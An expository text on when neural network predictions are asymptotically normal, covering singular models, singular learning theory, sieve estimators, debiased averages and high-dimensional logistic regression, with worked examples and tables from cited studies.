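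Measurements on trained networks do not settle whether predictions are asymptotically normal. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found the Hessian "very singular" and warned that methods that assume an invertible Hessian need modification. But many zero eigenvalues are compatible with both a constant rank, which leaves predictions normal, and a drop in rank, which does not.

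### One surplus tanh unit

The smallest example is f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with noise of variance 1 and a true function of zero. Let b range over an interval that excludes zero, say from 0.1 to 10. The network then computes the true function exactly when a = 0, whatever the value of b, so the true parameters form a line. The gradient is

g(x) = (tanh(bx), a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)))

Away from the line, its two entries are linearly independent functions of x, and I has rank 2. On the line, the second entry is zero and the rank is 1.

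The range condition holds here, but the pseudo-inverse formula still fails. At a point (0, b), the gradient is (tanh(bx₀), 0), which is orthogonal to the flat direction (0, 1). The formula gives the variance tanh²(bx₀)/(nA(b)), where A(b) = E[tanh²(bx)]. This would be correct if b were known, but b is estimated from the data and the variance changes with b.

For a fixed b, the model is a linear regression on the single variable tanh(bx). Its least-squares coefficient satisfies √n â(b) ≈ Z(b)/√A(b), where

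Z(b) = (1/√n) Σᵢ εᵢ tanh(bxᵢ)/√A(b)

and εᵢ is the noise in example i. By the central limit theorem Z(b) is approximately standard normal. Twice the log-likelihood ratio between this fit and the zero function is approximately Z(b)², which has the classical chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Maximum likelihood also maximises over b, so that

2 × log-likelihood ratio → max_b Z(b)²

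The variables Z(b) form a Gaussian process, a family of jointly normal variables, one for each b. The fitted prediction at x₀, multiplied by √n, tends to tanh(b̂x₀)Z(b̂)/√A(b̂), where b̂ maximises Z(b)². As n grows, b̂ does not converge to any fixed value.

If the inputs are standard normal, the correlation between Z(0.1) and Z(10) is 0.83. Even if the optimiser could choose only between these two values of b, the expected maximum of Z² would be 1 + (2/π)√(1 − 0.83²) = 1.35, against 1 for the chi-square variable. A nominal 5% test of the zero function would reject it in more than 7% of samples. Searching the whole interval can only increase both figures.

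The limiting distribution of the prediction is also not normal. For any x₀ other than zero, its density falls to zero at the true value, where a normal density would peak. This is because the prediction at x₀ is close to the true value of zero only if Z(b) is close to zero for all b at once. Z(0.1) lies within 0.1 of zero in 8% of samples, but Z(0.1) and Z(10) both do so in only 1%.

Software that computes the delta variance would not flag the problem. The fitted â is not exactly zero, so I is invertible at θ̂. The small factor â appears in both the gradient and I and cancels, leaving a finite and plausible variance for the prediction. The problem is visible in the standard error of b̂, which is proportional to 1/(|â|√n). Since â is of order 1/√n, this standard error does not shrink as n grows.

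### How large the maximum can become

The distortion in this example is mild because the curves tanh(bx) all resemble one another. Fukumizu, in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (2003), showed that it is much worse when the hidden units also have biases and there is no limit on their weights. Near the true function, the model is a collection of one-parameter models, one for each direction in which the function can change. Each direction has an approximately standard normal score, like Z(b), and the fit follows the direction with the largest score. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m), so the log-likelihood ratio is unbounded if the network has unlimited numbers of nearly uncorrelated directions.

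A surplus tanh unit with very large input weights is nearly a step function, and its bias can move the step so far into the tail of the input distribution that only a tiny share of inputs lies beyond it. Steps placed further and further out are nearly uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Fukumizu proves that, as the sample grows, the probability that the log-likelihood ratio stays below any fixed bound tends to zero.

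With two or more surplus units, he also shows that the log-likelihood ratio is at least of order log n, for binary outcomes as well as for normal noise. The difference of two steep tanh units is a bump over an interval, and a network can place the bump anywhere. He divides the input range into m intervals that carry equal information, so the scores of the m bumps are uncorrelated. If m grows like a small enough power of n (his proof uses a power below 1/11), the normal approximation holds for all m scores together, and the largest squared score grows in proportion to log n, which gives the lower bound. Hagiwara and colleagues had found the same order for least squares in 2000. The rate depends on the directions available, and for a single step unit and a true function of zero the order is only log log n.

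This result carries over to predictions. In least squares with a true function of zero, the drop in the sum of squares equals the sum of the squared fitted values, so the mean squared prediction over the training inputs is 2σ²/n times the log-likelihood ratio. In classical theory, that ratio converges to a fixed distribution, and prediction errors are of order 1/√n. Here the mean squared error is at least of order (log n)/n, and the predictions multiplied by √n no longer have a limiting distribution. The extra log n factor grows slowly, from 6.9 at a thousand examples to 13.8 at a million.

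*Asymptotic statistics for multilayer perceptron with ReLu hidden units* (Rynkiewicz, 2018) studies one hidden layer of ReLU units with bounded weights. To avoid differentiating at the kinks, it uses the difference between a candidate function and the best one, divided by the size of that difference. The drop in the sum of squares then tends to σ² times the maximum of the squared positive part of a Gaussian process over the limits of these normalised differences. Bounding the weights keeps this maximum finite, so overfitting stays bounded as n grows, but its distribution is not chi-square, and its size depends on how many directions the bound allows. Extreme input weights contribute most to overfitting, so Rynkiewicz recommends weight decay, as long as the remaining weights are large enough to represent the true function.

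### What takes the place of p/2

In a regular model, one with identifiable parameters and an invertible I, the expected prediction error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is p/(2n). This holds for both maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In a singular model, the two methods have different expected errors.

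Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, calculated the difference exactly for a toy model. The data are normal vectors in d + 2 dimensions whose mean lies on a cone. One parameter gives the distance from the apex along the cone and d others give the direction, so p = d + 1. The true mean is at the apex, where the direction has no effect, as b has none in a·tanh(bx) when a = 0. The constant c is the width of the cone.

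| Method | n × expected error | Value for d = 100, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, large d | [1 + 2c√(2d/π) + c²(d + 1)]/(2(1 + c²)) | 29.5 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior on the distance | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | (d + 1)/2 | 50.5 |
| Regular model with d + 1 parameters | (d + 1)/2 | 50.5 |

A very narrow cone behaves like a line with one parameter, and a very wide cone behaves like a flat space with d + 1 parameters. The error of maximum likelihood therefore depends on the shape of the model as well as on p. Amari and colleagues found the same two Bayesian values for a network with one tanh unit.

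The uniform prior does so well because the truth is at the apex. All directions give the same distribution there, so a prior that is uniform over the parameters puts infinitely more density on the apex than on any other distribution. This favours the smaller model before any data are seen, which helps in this example because the smaller model is true. The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of I, is zero at the apex and so has none of this advantage. Amari and colleagues therefore warn that priors must be chosen with great care in singular models.

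Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory generalises these calculations. Let K(θ) be the expected loss at θ minus its minimum. The theory considers the volume of the weights for which K(θ) is less than ε. As ε shrinks, this volume is proportional to

ε^ℓ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent ℓ is the *learning coefficient*, also known as the real log canonical threshold, and m is a whole number with a much smaller effect. In a regular model K is quadratic near θ*, so the weights with K < ε fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), so ℓ = p/2. In the tanh example K = a²A(b)/2, so the condition K < ε restricts only a, to a strip of width proportional to √ε. Hence ℓ = 1/2, although p/2 = 1. Harmless symmetries also lower ℓ, which equals r/2 when I has constant rank r.

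The logarithm can appear at a singular point. For f(x) = abx with a true slope of zero, K is proportional to (ab)². The area of the unit square in which ab < t is t(1 + log(1/t)), so ℓ is again 1/2 but m = 2. When the model contains the truth, ℓ is at most p/2.

As Murfet and colleagues explain, the expected error of Bayesian prediction is ℓ/n to leading order. For maximum likelihood it is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process and is generally larger than ℓ. In the tanh example, C is at least 0.68, half of the 1.35 calculated above, while ℓ is 0.5. Replacing p/2 with ℓ also changes the penalty for model size in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, from (p/2) log n to ℓ log n. A very large network that the classical criterion would reject can therefore score well.

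The theory is less useful for error bars. The quantity ℓ/n is an average error over all inputs, not a standard error at a particular x, and it describes the Bayesian average, whereas ordinary training returns a single weight vector.

### Inverting the Hessian of a singular model

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose covariance comes from an inverted Hessian. Murfet and colleagues object that the Hessian's determinant is zero at a singular point, and that the loss may not be approximately quadratic in the flat directions. The same objection applies to the covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n. Murfet and colleagues also extend it to a popular measure of a minimum's flatness, the volume of low-loss weights relative to ε^(p/2). In a regular model, this ratio approaches a constant that depends on the curvatures as ε shrinks. If only r < p directions have curvature,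 the ratio grows without limit, so the measure depends on the arbitrary choice of the tolerance ε.

They tested the objection on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They froze the early layers at a single best fit and then approximated Bayesian prediction in the last layer or the last two, which have 18 weights between them. One approximation drew samples from the posterior, and the other was Laplace's. For each method they regressed the prediction error on 1/n, and the slope estimates ℓ for exact Bayesian prediction or C for a single fit. Their results, rounded, were:

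| Early hidden layers | Activation between the last two layers | Single best fit | Sampling, last two layers | Sampling, last layer | Laplace, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 2,155 |
| 5 | none | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,039 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1,121 |
| 5 | ReLU | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1,416 |

The Laplace approximation in the last two layers gave infinite slopes. Sampling beat the single fit in all four networks, in line with the theory. The Laplace figures are weaker evidence. With the early layers frozen, the prediction is linear in the last layer's weights, so with normal noise and a normal prior their posterior is exactly normal and Laplace should match sampling. The several-hundredfold gap between the two in the last layer must therefore come from how the experiment computed the approximation, and the same fault may have affected the two-layer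 results.

Murfet and colleagues also estimated ℓ directly, for a network with five ReLU units and 21 weights trained on 1,000 examples. Their method uses the fact that ℓ is the rate at which the expected total loss rises with the temperature of the posterior. A higher temperature spreads the samples further from the optimum. For true functions with three, four and five units, the estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56, far below p/2 = 10.5. They increase as the theory predicts, because a more complex true function leaves fewer surplus weights.

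The level is hard to believe for the five-unit truth, which has no redundant unit. The five rescaling symmetries leave 16 determined directions. The kinks of the five units lie on five different lines, so the derivatives in these 16 directions are linearly independent and the loss is quadratic in them, which gives ℓ = 8. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the loss is not quadratic, but a poor estimate is the more likely explanation.

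Later work checked the estimators against exact values, which exist mainly for deep linear networks (those without activation functions). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports accurate estimates in such networks with up to 100 million parameters, but no exact value was then known for any deep nonlinear network. The estimates are of a *local* coefficient, which *Almost Bayesian* (2025) defines by counting only the low-loss weights within a ball around one weight vector. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for methods of sampling near a weight vector, with exact local coefficients even at points where they differ from the global one. The results on linear networks are encouraging but do not establish that the estimators are accurate for networks with activation functions.

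### Targets that are almost a smaller network

All the failures of normality above require that a smaller network compute the true function exactly, which is unlikely for any real target. A theorem by Chatterjee and Sudijono supports this objection. If the inputs have a density and the mean outcome depends on the input in any way, then even a network with a single sigmoid unit has, at its best weights, a lower expected squared error than the best constant. They prove it by finding a half-space whose indicator is correlated with the outcome and approximating that indicator with a steep sigmoid.

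The theorem also applies to the residuals of a smaller network. If that network does not compute the true mean exactly, adding a unit fitted to its residuals lowers the expected error. The best larger network, if a best one exists, therefore has a redundant unit only if a smaller network computes the true mean exactly. Otherwise, for one hidden layer of logistic units, Fukumizu's condition makes I invertible, and the classical theorem applies in the limit.

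They also prove that most parametric models lack this ability to learn something from any relationship. Suppose a smooth model can compute a constant function, I is invertible there, and parameters are close whenever their functions are close. Then, under mild further conditions, there is a target that varies with x but whose best fit by the model is still the constant. Logistic regression with one input is an example. If the probability of success is 1/2 plus a small even function of x with mean zero, and x is standard normal, the best logistic curve in squared error is flat at 1/2. The network γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic function, always fits better than a constant when the target varies with x. It has only two more parameters than logistic regression, but it is no longer identifiable, because when δ = 0, α and β can take any value without changing the function.

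The reason is that the network can move away from the constant function in a different direction for every pair (α, β), and no nonconstant target is uncorrelated with all of these directions. An identifiable model with p parameters has only p directions, so some target is uncorrelated with all of them. Chatterjee and Sudijono suggest that non-identifiability is what distinguishes networks from other smooth parametric models. Their theorems concern the best fit with unlimited data. With finite data, having so many directions also lets a surplus unit fit noise, as in the tanh example.

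The normal approximation can also need a very large sample. In the example of a·tanh(bx) with standard normal inputs and noise variance 1, suppose the true b is 1 and the true a is positive instead of zero. The information matrix I is now invertible, and b̂ has a standard error of about 6.5/(a√n). Suppose the delta method needs this to be about 0.1, so that tanh(bx) is nearly linear in b over the spread of the estimate. That takes about 4,200 examples if a = 1, and about 420,000 if a = 0.1. With 10,000 examples and a = 0.1, the unit is easy to detect, since a would be more than six standard errors from zero if b were known, but b̂ still has a standard error of 0.65 around a true value of 1.

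For every fixed nonzero a, the normal limit is correct, but the required sample size grows like 1/a², so no single n is large enough for all true functions. Hodges's estimator has the same defect. Fukumizu proposed deleting or merging units during training whenever this changes the function by less than a threshold proportional to 1/n, which keeps I invertible. The resulting standard errors are conditional on a choice made from the same data, and they don't account for samples in which the procedure would have kept the unit.

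Near-redundancy can also matter more than exact redundancy. The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network of 128 tanh units without biases (256 weights) that learns the zero function from standard normal inputs. It expands the network's function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for normal inputs. The squared coefficients fall off so fast that only about the first (log n)² of them can be detected from n examples. The measured learning coefficient rose with n at about that rate, and would reach its theoretical limit only at an astronomically large sample size. The post's author had put the limit at 64 and later conceded that this was too high, but maintained that the argument still holds. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, replied that in two-layer linear networks and some ReLU networks the limit does not depend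 on the width, so the sample size needed to reach it need not grow with the width either.

The reply limits how far the example generalises, but it does not affect the tanh case, where the information matrix I has no gap between determined and flat directions. Its eigenvalues shrink gradually, and more of them rise above the noise as n grows, so the number of directions that matter increases even though p is fixed.

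## Networks that grow with the sample

The theorems so far keep p fixed while n grows. In practice, people train larger networks when they have more data, and a network of fixed size may not be able to represent the true function exactly. When p also grows, the results depend on how fast it grows. If p grows more slowly than n, the network can approximate an unknown function more and more closely, and some averages of its predictions are asymptotically normal even though single predictions converge slowly. If a penalty restrains most of the weights, an effective dimension can replace p in the error bounds. If p stays a fixed fraction of n, the classical formula fails even for logistic regression, which has no symmetries or redundant units.

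### Sieve estimators

A *sieve* is a sequence of model classes that grows with n. The class for each n is small enough to fit from n examples, and together the classes approximate every function in a large family. The target is now the true mean function f₀, and the weights are only used to compute it.

*Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) develops this theory for least-squares estimation of networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of r logistic units, which have p = r(d + 2) + 1 parameters. The absolute output weights, including the intercept, sum to at most V, and a similar bound applies to the weights entering each unit. The width r and both bounds increase with n. The inputs are fixed in advance, and the error of a fit is its root-mean-square distance from f₀ over the training inputs.

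The fit is consistent if

p V² log(pV)/n → 0

The reason is the maximisation over many directions, which also inflated the likelihood ratio for surplus units. Noise changes the training loss of a function f by an average of the terms εᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)), which is of order V/√n at most. The class contains roughly (pV)ᵖ noticeably different functions, and the largest of m normal variables is about √(2 log m) standard deviations, so the largest change is of order V√(p log(pV)/n). The condition makes this vanish as n grows. If each output weight stays bounded, V grows in proportion to r, and the width may grow at any rate slower than (n/log n)^(1/3).

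The error has two parts, the distance from f₀ to the nearest network in the class and an estimation error of order √(p log n/n). A wider network reduces the distance but increases the estimation error. For one input and a target that meets a smoothness condition on its Fourier transform, the width that best balances the two gives an error of order (n/log n)^(−1/3). As the number of inputs grows, the exponent approaches −1/4, but the rate stays slightly faster than (n/log n)^(−1/4).

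Shen and colleagues also prove a normality theorem:

(1/√n) Σᵢ [f̂(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)] → normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

Its conditions are stricter:

- pV log(pV) grows more slowly than n^(1/4), so that, with bounded output weights, a width just below n^(1/8)/(log n)² is allowed;
- the noise has a finite moment of order 2 + a, where p log n/Vᵃ → 0, which for bounded output weights means slightly more than three finite moments;
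- the networks approximate f₀, and small mixtures of f₀ with other networks in the class, with negligible error;
- the training loss is within o(1/n) of its minimum.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the width requires 8 times as much data under the consistency condition and 256 times as much under the normality condition. The approximation condition instead requires the network to be wide enough. For the one-input targets above, the known bound on the approximation error at width n^(1/8) is of order n^(−1/8), far larger than 1/√n.

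But the growth limit seems unnecessary for this average. The network has an intercept, so we can add a constant t to all its predictions. This changes the mean squared error by t² − 2tē, where ē is the average residual, and the best choice of t lowers it by ē². If the training loss is within o(1/n) of the minimum, ē must therefore be smaller than order 1/√n. The average prediction then equals the average outcome to that accuracy, so the left-hand side of the theorem is the sum of the noise terms divided by √n, which is asymptotically normal by the central limit theorem. The argument needs only a little slack in the bound V and works at any width, even for a network that fits every outcome exactly. Shen and colleagues suggest that the errors in a wide network might sum to nearly zero, leaving too little variation, but the match between average prediction and average outcome rules this out.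 Their theorem is correct, but it gives no evidence that a network of the permitted width has normal predictions anywhere else.

Fabozzi, Fallahgoul and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of ReLU FFN Sieve Estimators*, extended the results to ReLU networks with any fixed number of hidden layers. They bound every weight because ReLU outputs have no upper limit. This keeps the class small enough for the same counting argument and guarantees that a best network exists. Consistency requires only that f₀ be continuous. Normality also requires f₀ to have bounded derivatives, because the proof relies on a faster rate of approximation. The limit theorem again concerns the average over the training inputs, so the argument about the intercept also applies to it.

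### Why averages converge faster than single predictions

Suppose 8,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance 1. A network of steep sigmoid units could divide the interval into K = 20 bins and predict the mean outcome in each. Each bin holds 400 examples, so a prediction has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. The average prediction over the whole interval combines 20 independent bin means, so its standard error is 0.05/√20 = 1/√8,000 ≈ 0.011. With 40 bins, the standard error of a single prediction rises to 0.07, while that of the average stays at 0.011.

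The number of bins K has to grow with n, because a bin of fixed width gives a biased prediction at its edges. If f₀ has a slope of 4, the prediction at the edge of one of the 20 bins is off by 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, which is two standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval there covers the true value only 48% of the time. When K grows like n^(1/3), the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate, so coverage at the edges does not approach 95% as n grows. Using more bins than the most accurate fit would have makes the bias negligible but the interval wider. Either way, the error at a point shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

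The delta method expresses the same thing for any model that is linear in its coefficients. Let g(x) be the vector of features, which is also the prediction gradient, and consider the weighted average E[w(x)f(x)] for some weight function w. Its gradient is b = E[w(x)g(x)], and its delta variance is

(σ²/n) · bᵀ(E[ggᵀ])⁻¹b

The quadratic form is the mean square of the best approximation to w by a linear combination of the features, so it is at most E[w²], however many features there are. An average with a fixed weight function of finite mean square therefore has a standard error of at most order 1/√n. For a single prediction, the weight function is concentrated at one point. With K equally probable bins, w equals K on one bin and zero elsewhere, so E[w²] = K and the variance is Kσ²/n. For a general model with p linearly independent features, the delta variance of single predictions, averaged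 over the training inputs, is pσ²/n.

Statisticians call w the *Riesz representer* of the average. They call a quantity *smooth* if its first-order approximation has a representer with finite mean square.

### The n^(−1/4) condition and corrected averages

Many quantities of interest are not linear in the function. The integral of f² is an example. Its error is

∫ f̂² − ∫ f₀² = 2∫ f₀(f̂ − f₀) + ∫ (f̂ − f₀)²

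The first term on the right is a weighted average of the prediction error, which can be of order 1/√n. The second is a squared error and is negligible beside the first only if it shrinks faster than 1/√n. The root-mean-square error of f̂ must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so the network's error may be much larger than the standard error of the average it is used to estimate.

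This leaves the linear term, which is a problem for any network with a penalty or too few units. Such a fit is biased, and its average inherits the bias. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, remove it with a correction from semiparametric statistics. Suppose that we want the mean outcome if everyone received a treatment, where μ(x) is the mean outcome of treated people with characteristics x, π(x) is the probability that such a person receives the treatment, and nothing outside x affects both treatment and outcome. One network estimates μ and another estimates π. With tᵢ = 1 for treated people and 0 for others, the corrected estimate is

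(1/n) Σᵢ [μ̂(xᵢ) + tᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ))/π̂(xᵢ)]

The second term uses the residuals of treated people to estimate how far μ̂ is off on average. If we hold the two networks fixed and average over new data, the remaining bias is

E[(μ̂ − μ)(π̂ − π)/π̂]

This is a product of two errors, so it shrinks faster than 1/√n if each network's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If both errors are about 0.05 at n = 10,000 and π̂ is not close to zero, the product is about 0.0025, a quarter of 1/√n. An uncorrected average could be off by 0.05, five times 1/√n. The standard error of the corrected estimate is the standard deviation of the n terms in the sum, divided by √n, so computing it does not require a Hessian or any other p-by-p matrix.

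Farrell and colleagues prove that deep ReLU networks whose number of layers grows with n are accurate enough for this purpose if the target is smooth enough. Their result covers least squares, logistic regression and other losses whose excess over the minimum is comparable to the mean squared prediction error. They do not bound the individual weights or need to split the data, as analysts often do to fit the networks on one part and average over the other.

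The smoothness requirement is demanding. For fully connected networks, their bound on the mean squared error is of order n^(−β/(β+d)), ignoring logarithms, where β is the number of bounded derivatives of the target and d is the number of inputs. The bound shrinks faster than 1/√n only if β exceeds d. Their application to catalogue mailings has about 300,000 consumers and 150 characteristics, so the theorem, taken literally, would require more than 150 derivatives. The bound covers the worst function of a given smoothness, and a real target may be much easier to estimate, but the data do not establish that it is. In this application, the networks did at least as well as the best methods in an earlier study of the same data.

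The correction matters in forecasting too. Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, tests whether one forecasting rule has a lower expected loss than another when the evaluation loss differs from the training loss. An error of size a in the fitted rule shifts the uncorrected comparison by an amount proportional to a, so a must shrink faster than 1/√n, which a flexible network cannot achieve in general. After the correction, the shift is of order a² plus the product of a and the error in the estimated correction. If the two losses have the same minimiser, the first-order shift is already zero and no correction is needed. In simulations with ReLU probability forecasts, the corrected test rejected true hypotheses at a rate much closer to the nominal one. Bootstrapping the uncorrected test did not achieve this, because resampling reproduces the variability of a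 comparison but not its bias. In the neural-network simulations, the correction also lowered the test's power against some of the larger differences between rules.

### Coverage with random hidden weights

Confidence intervals from a growing network are easiest to evaluate at realistic sample sizes when the network is linear in its fitted weights. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, draw the hidden weights at random, keep them fixed, and fit only the K output weights by least squares with a small penalty λ. The model has no symmetries, and the hidden weights do not depend on the outcomes, so the analyst can treat them as known.

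Even so, the classical condition that the information matrix be invertible fails in the limit. Let A = E[ggᵀ] be the covariance matrix of the hidden units' outputs. As K grows, new units increasingly resemble old ones, and the smallest eigenvalue of A goes to zero at least as fast as K^(−2/q), where q measures the dimension of the set from which the hidden weights come. This holds for any hidden weights in a bounded set, including those of a trained network with one hidden layer if they stay in the set.

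Ballarin and colleagues replace invertibility with a condition on the quantity of interest alone. If b is its gradient with respect to the output weights and A_λ = A + λI, the ratio

bᵀA_λ⁻¹AA_λ⁻¹b / bᵀA_λ⁻¹b

must stay above some positive constant. If b is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, the ratio is a/(a + λ), which is near 1 when the data determine that direction and near 0 when the penalty does. The condition is a graded version of the range condition for the pseudo-inverse, which required g(x) to have no component along flat directions. Under it, and further conditions that keep the approximation error and the penalty's bias small, the estimate is asymptotically normal even if A is singular.

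They tested intervals for the integral of f² from −1 to 1, with one input, tanh units, noise variance 0.04 and λ = 10⁻⁶. One method computes the variance with a sandwich formula that includes the penalty. The other uses the Riesz representer, which is known here because the inputs are uniform. The table gives the range of coverage of nominal 95% intervals across three true functions and three distributions of the random weights, with 1,000 simulated data sets each.

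| n | Hidden units | Coverage, sandwich formula | Coverage, known representer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 89.8–92.8% | 87.6–91.3% |
| 300 | 20 | 93.1–94.3% | 92.2–93.7% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 93.5–95.0% | 93.8–95.3% |
| 3,000 | 40 | 94.1–95.4% | 94.1–95.1% |

If the true coverage is 95%, estimates from 1,000 simulations have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the results at n = 3,000 are consistent with 95% coverage.

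Choosing the penalty takes more care than choosing the width. With λ = 10⁻², Ballarin and colleagues found large biases and very poor coverage. They also computed bootstrap intervals for the peak height and a weighted average of a function with a narrow peak at zero. Intervals for the average had good coverage at every sample size when λ was 10⁻⁶. Raising λ to 10⁻⁴ affected the height much more than the average, because a penalty flattens a peak but changes an average only slightly. The ratio above fell with n for the average and stayed stable for the height, so a small ratio does not always mean poor intervals. All these experiments used a single input and an untrained hidden layer.

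Analysts sometimes use the same linear formula after training. In *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026) train a whole network, freeze every layer except the last, refit the last layer by maximum likelihood and apply the delta method to its weights alone. The frozen layers were also fitted to the outcomes and would differ with another training set, so an interval that treats them as known omits that part of the data variance.

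### Effective dimension

Sieve theory limits the number of weights. A penalty can instead limit how far most of the weights respond to noise. For this approach, *Estimation and inference for Deep Neuronal Networks* (Spokoiny, 2025) gives error bounds in which p does not appear.

Let F be the Hessian of the expected total loss at its minimiser θ*, including any penalty. With weight decay, F = n(H* + λI). Let ξ be the gradient of the random part of the total loss, meaning the loss minus its expectation. Two numbers determine the accuracy of the normal approximation:

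- the effective dimension, p_eff = tr(F⁻¹Var(ξ));
- the effective sample size, N, which is the smallest eigenvalue of F.

If the model is correct and there is no penalty, p_eff equals p. With weight decay, if H* and G* are equal and have eigenvalues hⱼ, then p_eff = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ). A direction with hⱼ much larger than λ adds nearly one to p_eff, and a direction in which the loss is flat (hⱼ = 0) adds nothing.

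The main result replaces the limit theorem with a bound at a given sample size. Up to constants, and with high probability,

|F^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ* + F⁻¹ξ)| ≤ p_eff/√N

The estimation error is therefore −F⁻¹ξ plus a remainder. The first term is linear in the noise and so approximately normal. It has size √p_eff on this scale, so the remainder is relatively small if p_eff is much smaller than N. The error bar of a single prediction requires the stricter condition that p_eff² be much smaller than N, because the linear part of a standardised prediction error has size 1 and the bound on the remainder is still p_eff/√N.

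The proof is short because the theorem assumes that the random part of the loss is linear in θ. The Hessian is then the same for every data set, so the proof doesn't need Step 3 of the classical argument, the law of large numbers for the Hessian. The only random quantity is ξ, and the proof only has to work out how far the minimiser of a fixed convex function moves when a small linear term is added. The theorem also assumes that ξ has light tails and that the expected penalised loss is strongly convex with controlled third derivatives. Generalised linear models such as logistic regression meet the linearity assumption when the inputs are fixed.

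The bound may not be useful even when a penalty makes p_eff small. Suppose that H* has infinitely many eigenvalues 1/k², for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and that λ = 10⁻⁴. The effective dimension is then about 157, although p is infinite. But the smallest eigenvalue of F is nλ, so a million examples give N = 100, which is less than 157. With 10⁸ examples, N is 10,000, and p_eff/√N is still 1.6. A bound for single predictions would need at least several hundred million examples. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, since N describes the least determined direction and most predictions depend little on that direction.

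A neural network violates both main assumptions because its loss is not convex and, in the squared loss, the noise multiplies f(x; θ), which is not linear in θ. Spokoiny handles non-convexity by considering only a neighbourhood of θ* and assuming a *warm start*, meaning that the optimiser begins inside a region where the loss is convex. The theory gives no method for finding such a starting point.

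For the nonlinearity, Spokoiny uses a device called *calming*, which adds parameters. The hidden units' outputs U become free parameters, and so does a vector z of smoothed predictions. Penalties tie them to the values that the network would compute. With outcomes Y, a fixed smoothing matrix S, activation function s, input weights W and output weights β, the loss becomes

(μ²/2)|SY − z|² + ½|z − SUβ|² + ½|U − s(Wx)|² + ridge penalties on W, U, β and z

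where μ² is a weight on the data term. Noise now enters only through the product of SY and z, which is linear in z. There are more parameters than before, since U has an entry for every unit and every training example, but the effective dimension is at most E|Sε|², the expected squared length of the smoothed noise. Spokoiny calls this a blessing of dimension, because the additional parameters improve the shape of the loss without adding noise.

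For one hidden layer, Spokoiny (2025), in *Estimation and Inference for smooth DNNs*, states the resulting theorem with explicit constants. The activation is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. On an event of high probability, the error of any linear function of the parameters equals its linear part plus a remainder proportional to |Sε|². The conditions include an upper limit b₀ on the length of β and a lower limit on the penalty λ_U for the hidden outputs:

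λ_U ≥ 4 + 3b₀²/2

With b₀ = 2, the value given as an example, λ_U must be at least 10. The term that ties U to the network has weight 1, so at λ_U = 10 the best U, ignoring the rest of the loss, is one eleventh of what the hidden units compute. The theorem therefore covers an estimator that differs substantially from an ordinary trained network. Another condition requires the effective sample size to be at least about 500 times the effective dimension. Effective sample size is defined here through the influence of single examples on the hidden units.

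Spokoiny extends the construction layer by layer to networks with several hidden layers and states a lemma that the Hessian is positive definite near the target if the penalties are large enough. An expansion also requires a bound on the third derivatives, and Spokoiny states no expansion for this case. The claim that normality holds under any amount of over-parameterisation is therefore proved only for the relaxed and penalised estimator in networks with one hidden layer.

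### When p is a fixed fraction of n

Older theory for exponential families shows that the normal approximation to the MLE holds if p²/n tends to zero, which is Spokoiny's condition without a penalty. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that it is a mistake to trust the classical formulas when n is 5 or 10 times p, as statisticians often have.

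The main simulations use n = 4,000 and p = 800, so κ = p/n = 0.2. The inputs are independent normal variables, and the true log-odds have variance γ² = 5, so most true probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99. The model is correct and identifiable, and a finite MLE exists. Classical theory still fails in three ways.

Estimates are biased away from zero. On average, the estimated coefficient is 1.499 times the true one. A patient whose true probability is 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, and multiplying this by 1.499 gives log-odds that correspond to a probability of 0.96.

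The estimates are also more variable than I⁻¹/n predicts. When a coefficient's true value is zero, the classical standard deviation of its estimate is 2.66, but the standard deviation across 10,000 simulated data sets is 4.75. The standard errors the software R computes from the fitted model vary between data sets but never reach 4.5.

Finally, likelihood-ratio tests reject too often. When a coefficient is truly zero, the p-value falls below 5% in 10.8% of samples and below 0.01% in 0.136% of samples, the latter almost 14 times the expected rate. The relative excess is largest for very small p-values, the ones that matter when an analyst tests hundreds of variables at once.

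For a new patient, the estimated log-odds are 1.499 times the true log-odds plus an error with variance κ × 4.744² = 4.5, where 4.744 is the theoretical standard deviation. The error's standard deviation is therefore 2.1, while the delta method with I⁻¹/n gives 1.2. For the patient with a true probability of 0.9, a nominal 95% interval built from the delta-method standard error covers the true value about 67% of the time.

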